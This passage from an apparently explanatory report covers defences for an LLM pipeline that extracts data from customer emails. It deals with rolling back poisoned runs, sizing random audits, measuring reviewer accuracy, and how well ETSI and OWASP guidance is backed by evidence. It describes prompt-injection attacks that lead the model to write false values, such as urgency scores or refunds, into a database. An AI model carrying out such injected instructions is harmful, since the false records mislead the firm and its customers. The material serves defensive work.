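This assumes the firm has added a `withdrawn` column and that its programs skip rows marked true. Deleting the rows would also remove them from use, but would destroy evidence and any corrections employees had made by hand. The firm has to fix the cause before processing the emails again, because the same model and prompt would probably return the same false values.

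Rolling back a load doesn't undo letters already sent or payments already made. The firm should record which actions each row triggered, and it can delay the irreversible ones until somebody has checked the run. ETSI recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state, and requires them to create, test and maintain a recovery plan. A firm that has never tested withdrawing a run may discover too late that one of its programs ignores the `withdrawn` column.

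### How many rows to audit

Some false rows will pass every automatic check, and only a person who reads the emails can find them. Suppose 0.1% of rows are bad. The chance that a random sample of n rows contains no bad row is 0.999ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the firm needs:

```text
1 − 0.999ⁿ ≥ 0.95
n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995
```

The required sample grows quickly as bad rows become rarer:

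| Share of bad rows | Sample for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The formula treats the run as part of a much larger stream of tickets. If a single run of 10,000 contains exactly 10 bad rows, a sample of about 2,590 is enough, because each good row the reviewer checks raises the share of bad rows among those left. The sample must also be random, because checking only the first 3,000 rows would miss an attack that began later in the run.

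The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognizes every bad row. A reviewer who notices only 80% of them needs to check about 3,740 rows for the same 95% chance, and one who notices half needs about 5,990. If the reviewer who notices half stops at 2,995, the chance of finding a bad row falls to about 78%. Reviewers will probably become less accurate over the day, because almost every row is correct and the work is dull.

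The firm can measure what share of errors reviewers catch by mixing in rows it has deliberately made wrong. If a reviewer finds 40 of 50, then 80% is a reasonable estimate, provided that real false values are about as easy to spot. Reviewers also need written standards for each field. Two careful people may disagree about whether an email deserves a 2 or a 3, and without a standard the audit result would depend on who did the review.

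Checking 3,000 rows at one minute per email takes 50 hours, which is hard to justify for every run. If the firm runs the process nightly, it could check 100 random rows from each run and reach 3,000 in a month, which would reveal a steady problem. But if an attack affects 0.1% of the rows on one night only, a sample of 100 has less than a 10% chance of including any of them.

When the firm finds one bad row, it can study the email that produced it and search for similar emails, which may turn up the other bad rows. Checking every row that could do the most damage may take less time than checking a large sample of all rows. Reading all 400 tickets with an urgency of 5 takes less than seven hours, though it would miss an urgent ticket that the model had wrongly scored as a 1.

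### Published guidance and the evidence behind it

David C based his advice on ETSI TS 104 223, a technical specification that ETSI published in April 2025. ETSI revised it and adopted it as a European standard, EN 304 223, on December 8, 2025, the same day that David C's article appeared. The provisions in this table come from the newer version:

| Practice | Guidance that supports it | Evidence |
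|---|---|---|
| Validating output | OWASP; ETSI 5.1.2-2 | tested in combination |
| Comparing values with trusted records | OWASP 2026, as summarized by Citadelo | tested in combination |
| Minimal permissions | David C; ETSI 5.1.2-6 | tested on a chatbot |
| Approval for consequential actions | OWASP, as reported by SC Media; ETSI 5.1.4-3 | judgment |
| Staging and quarantine | David C's general advice on deterministic safeguards | judgment |
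| Source labels | OWASP's advice on external content, as reported by SC Media | judgment for labels in a database |
| Logs and alerts | OWASP; David C; ETSI 5.4.2-1 and 5.4.2-2 | judgment |
| Rollback | ETSI 5.2.1-3.1 and 5.2.2-5 | judgment |
| Random audits | ETSI 5.4.2-4, on monitoring performance | exact arithmetic, unmeasured reviewers |

Security standards often correspond only loosely to specific record checks. ETSI 5.1.2-2, for example, requires systems to withstand attacks and unexpected inputs but leaves the method to the developer. A firm could meet it without a staging table, and having one doesn't guarantee compliance.

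The evidence is strongest for restricting database permissions. In the bookshop test by Pedro and colleagues, a read-only role stopped all four attacks designed to change data. They did not test a loader with an insert-only role, but the database enforces both roles in the same way.

The evidence for validation and trusted records comes mainly from Koide and colleagues, who tested them together with a hardened prompt. The combination protected GPT-5 far better than Llama 4 Maverick. It also added about three seconds of processing and at least 573 input tokens per website. Adding 573 tokens to each of 10,000 emails would cost about $11 at the batch price of Claude Opus 5.5.

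The practices marked "judgment" are familiar from ordinary data work, where they also help with accidental errors. That is a good reason to adopt them, but it doesn't show how many injected values they would stop.

The firm can fill part of this gap without calling a model. Because the load step is ordinary code, a developer can write a few hundred test replies by hand, including one with an urgency of 9, one with a refund for an order that doesn't exist, one cut off mid-summary and one for a customer called O'Brien. After every change, the developer can run them through the load step and check that O'Brien's row loads with its apostrophe intact and that the other three don't load.
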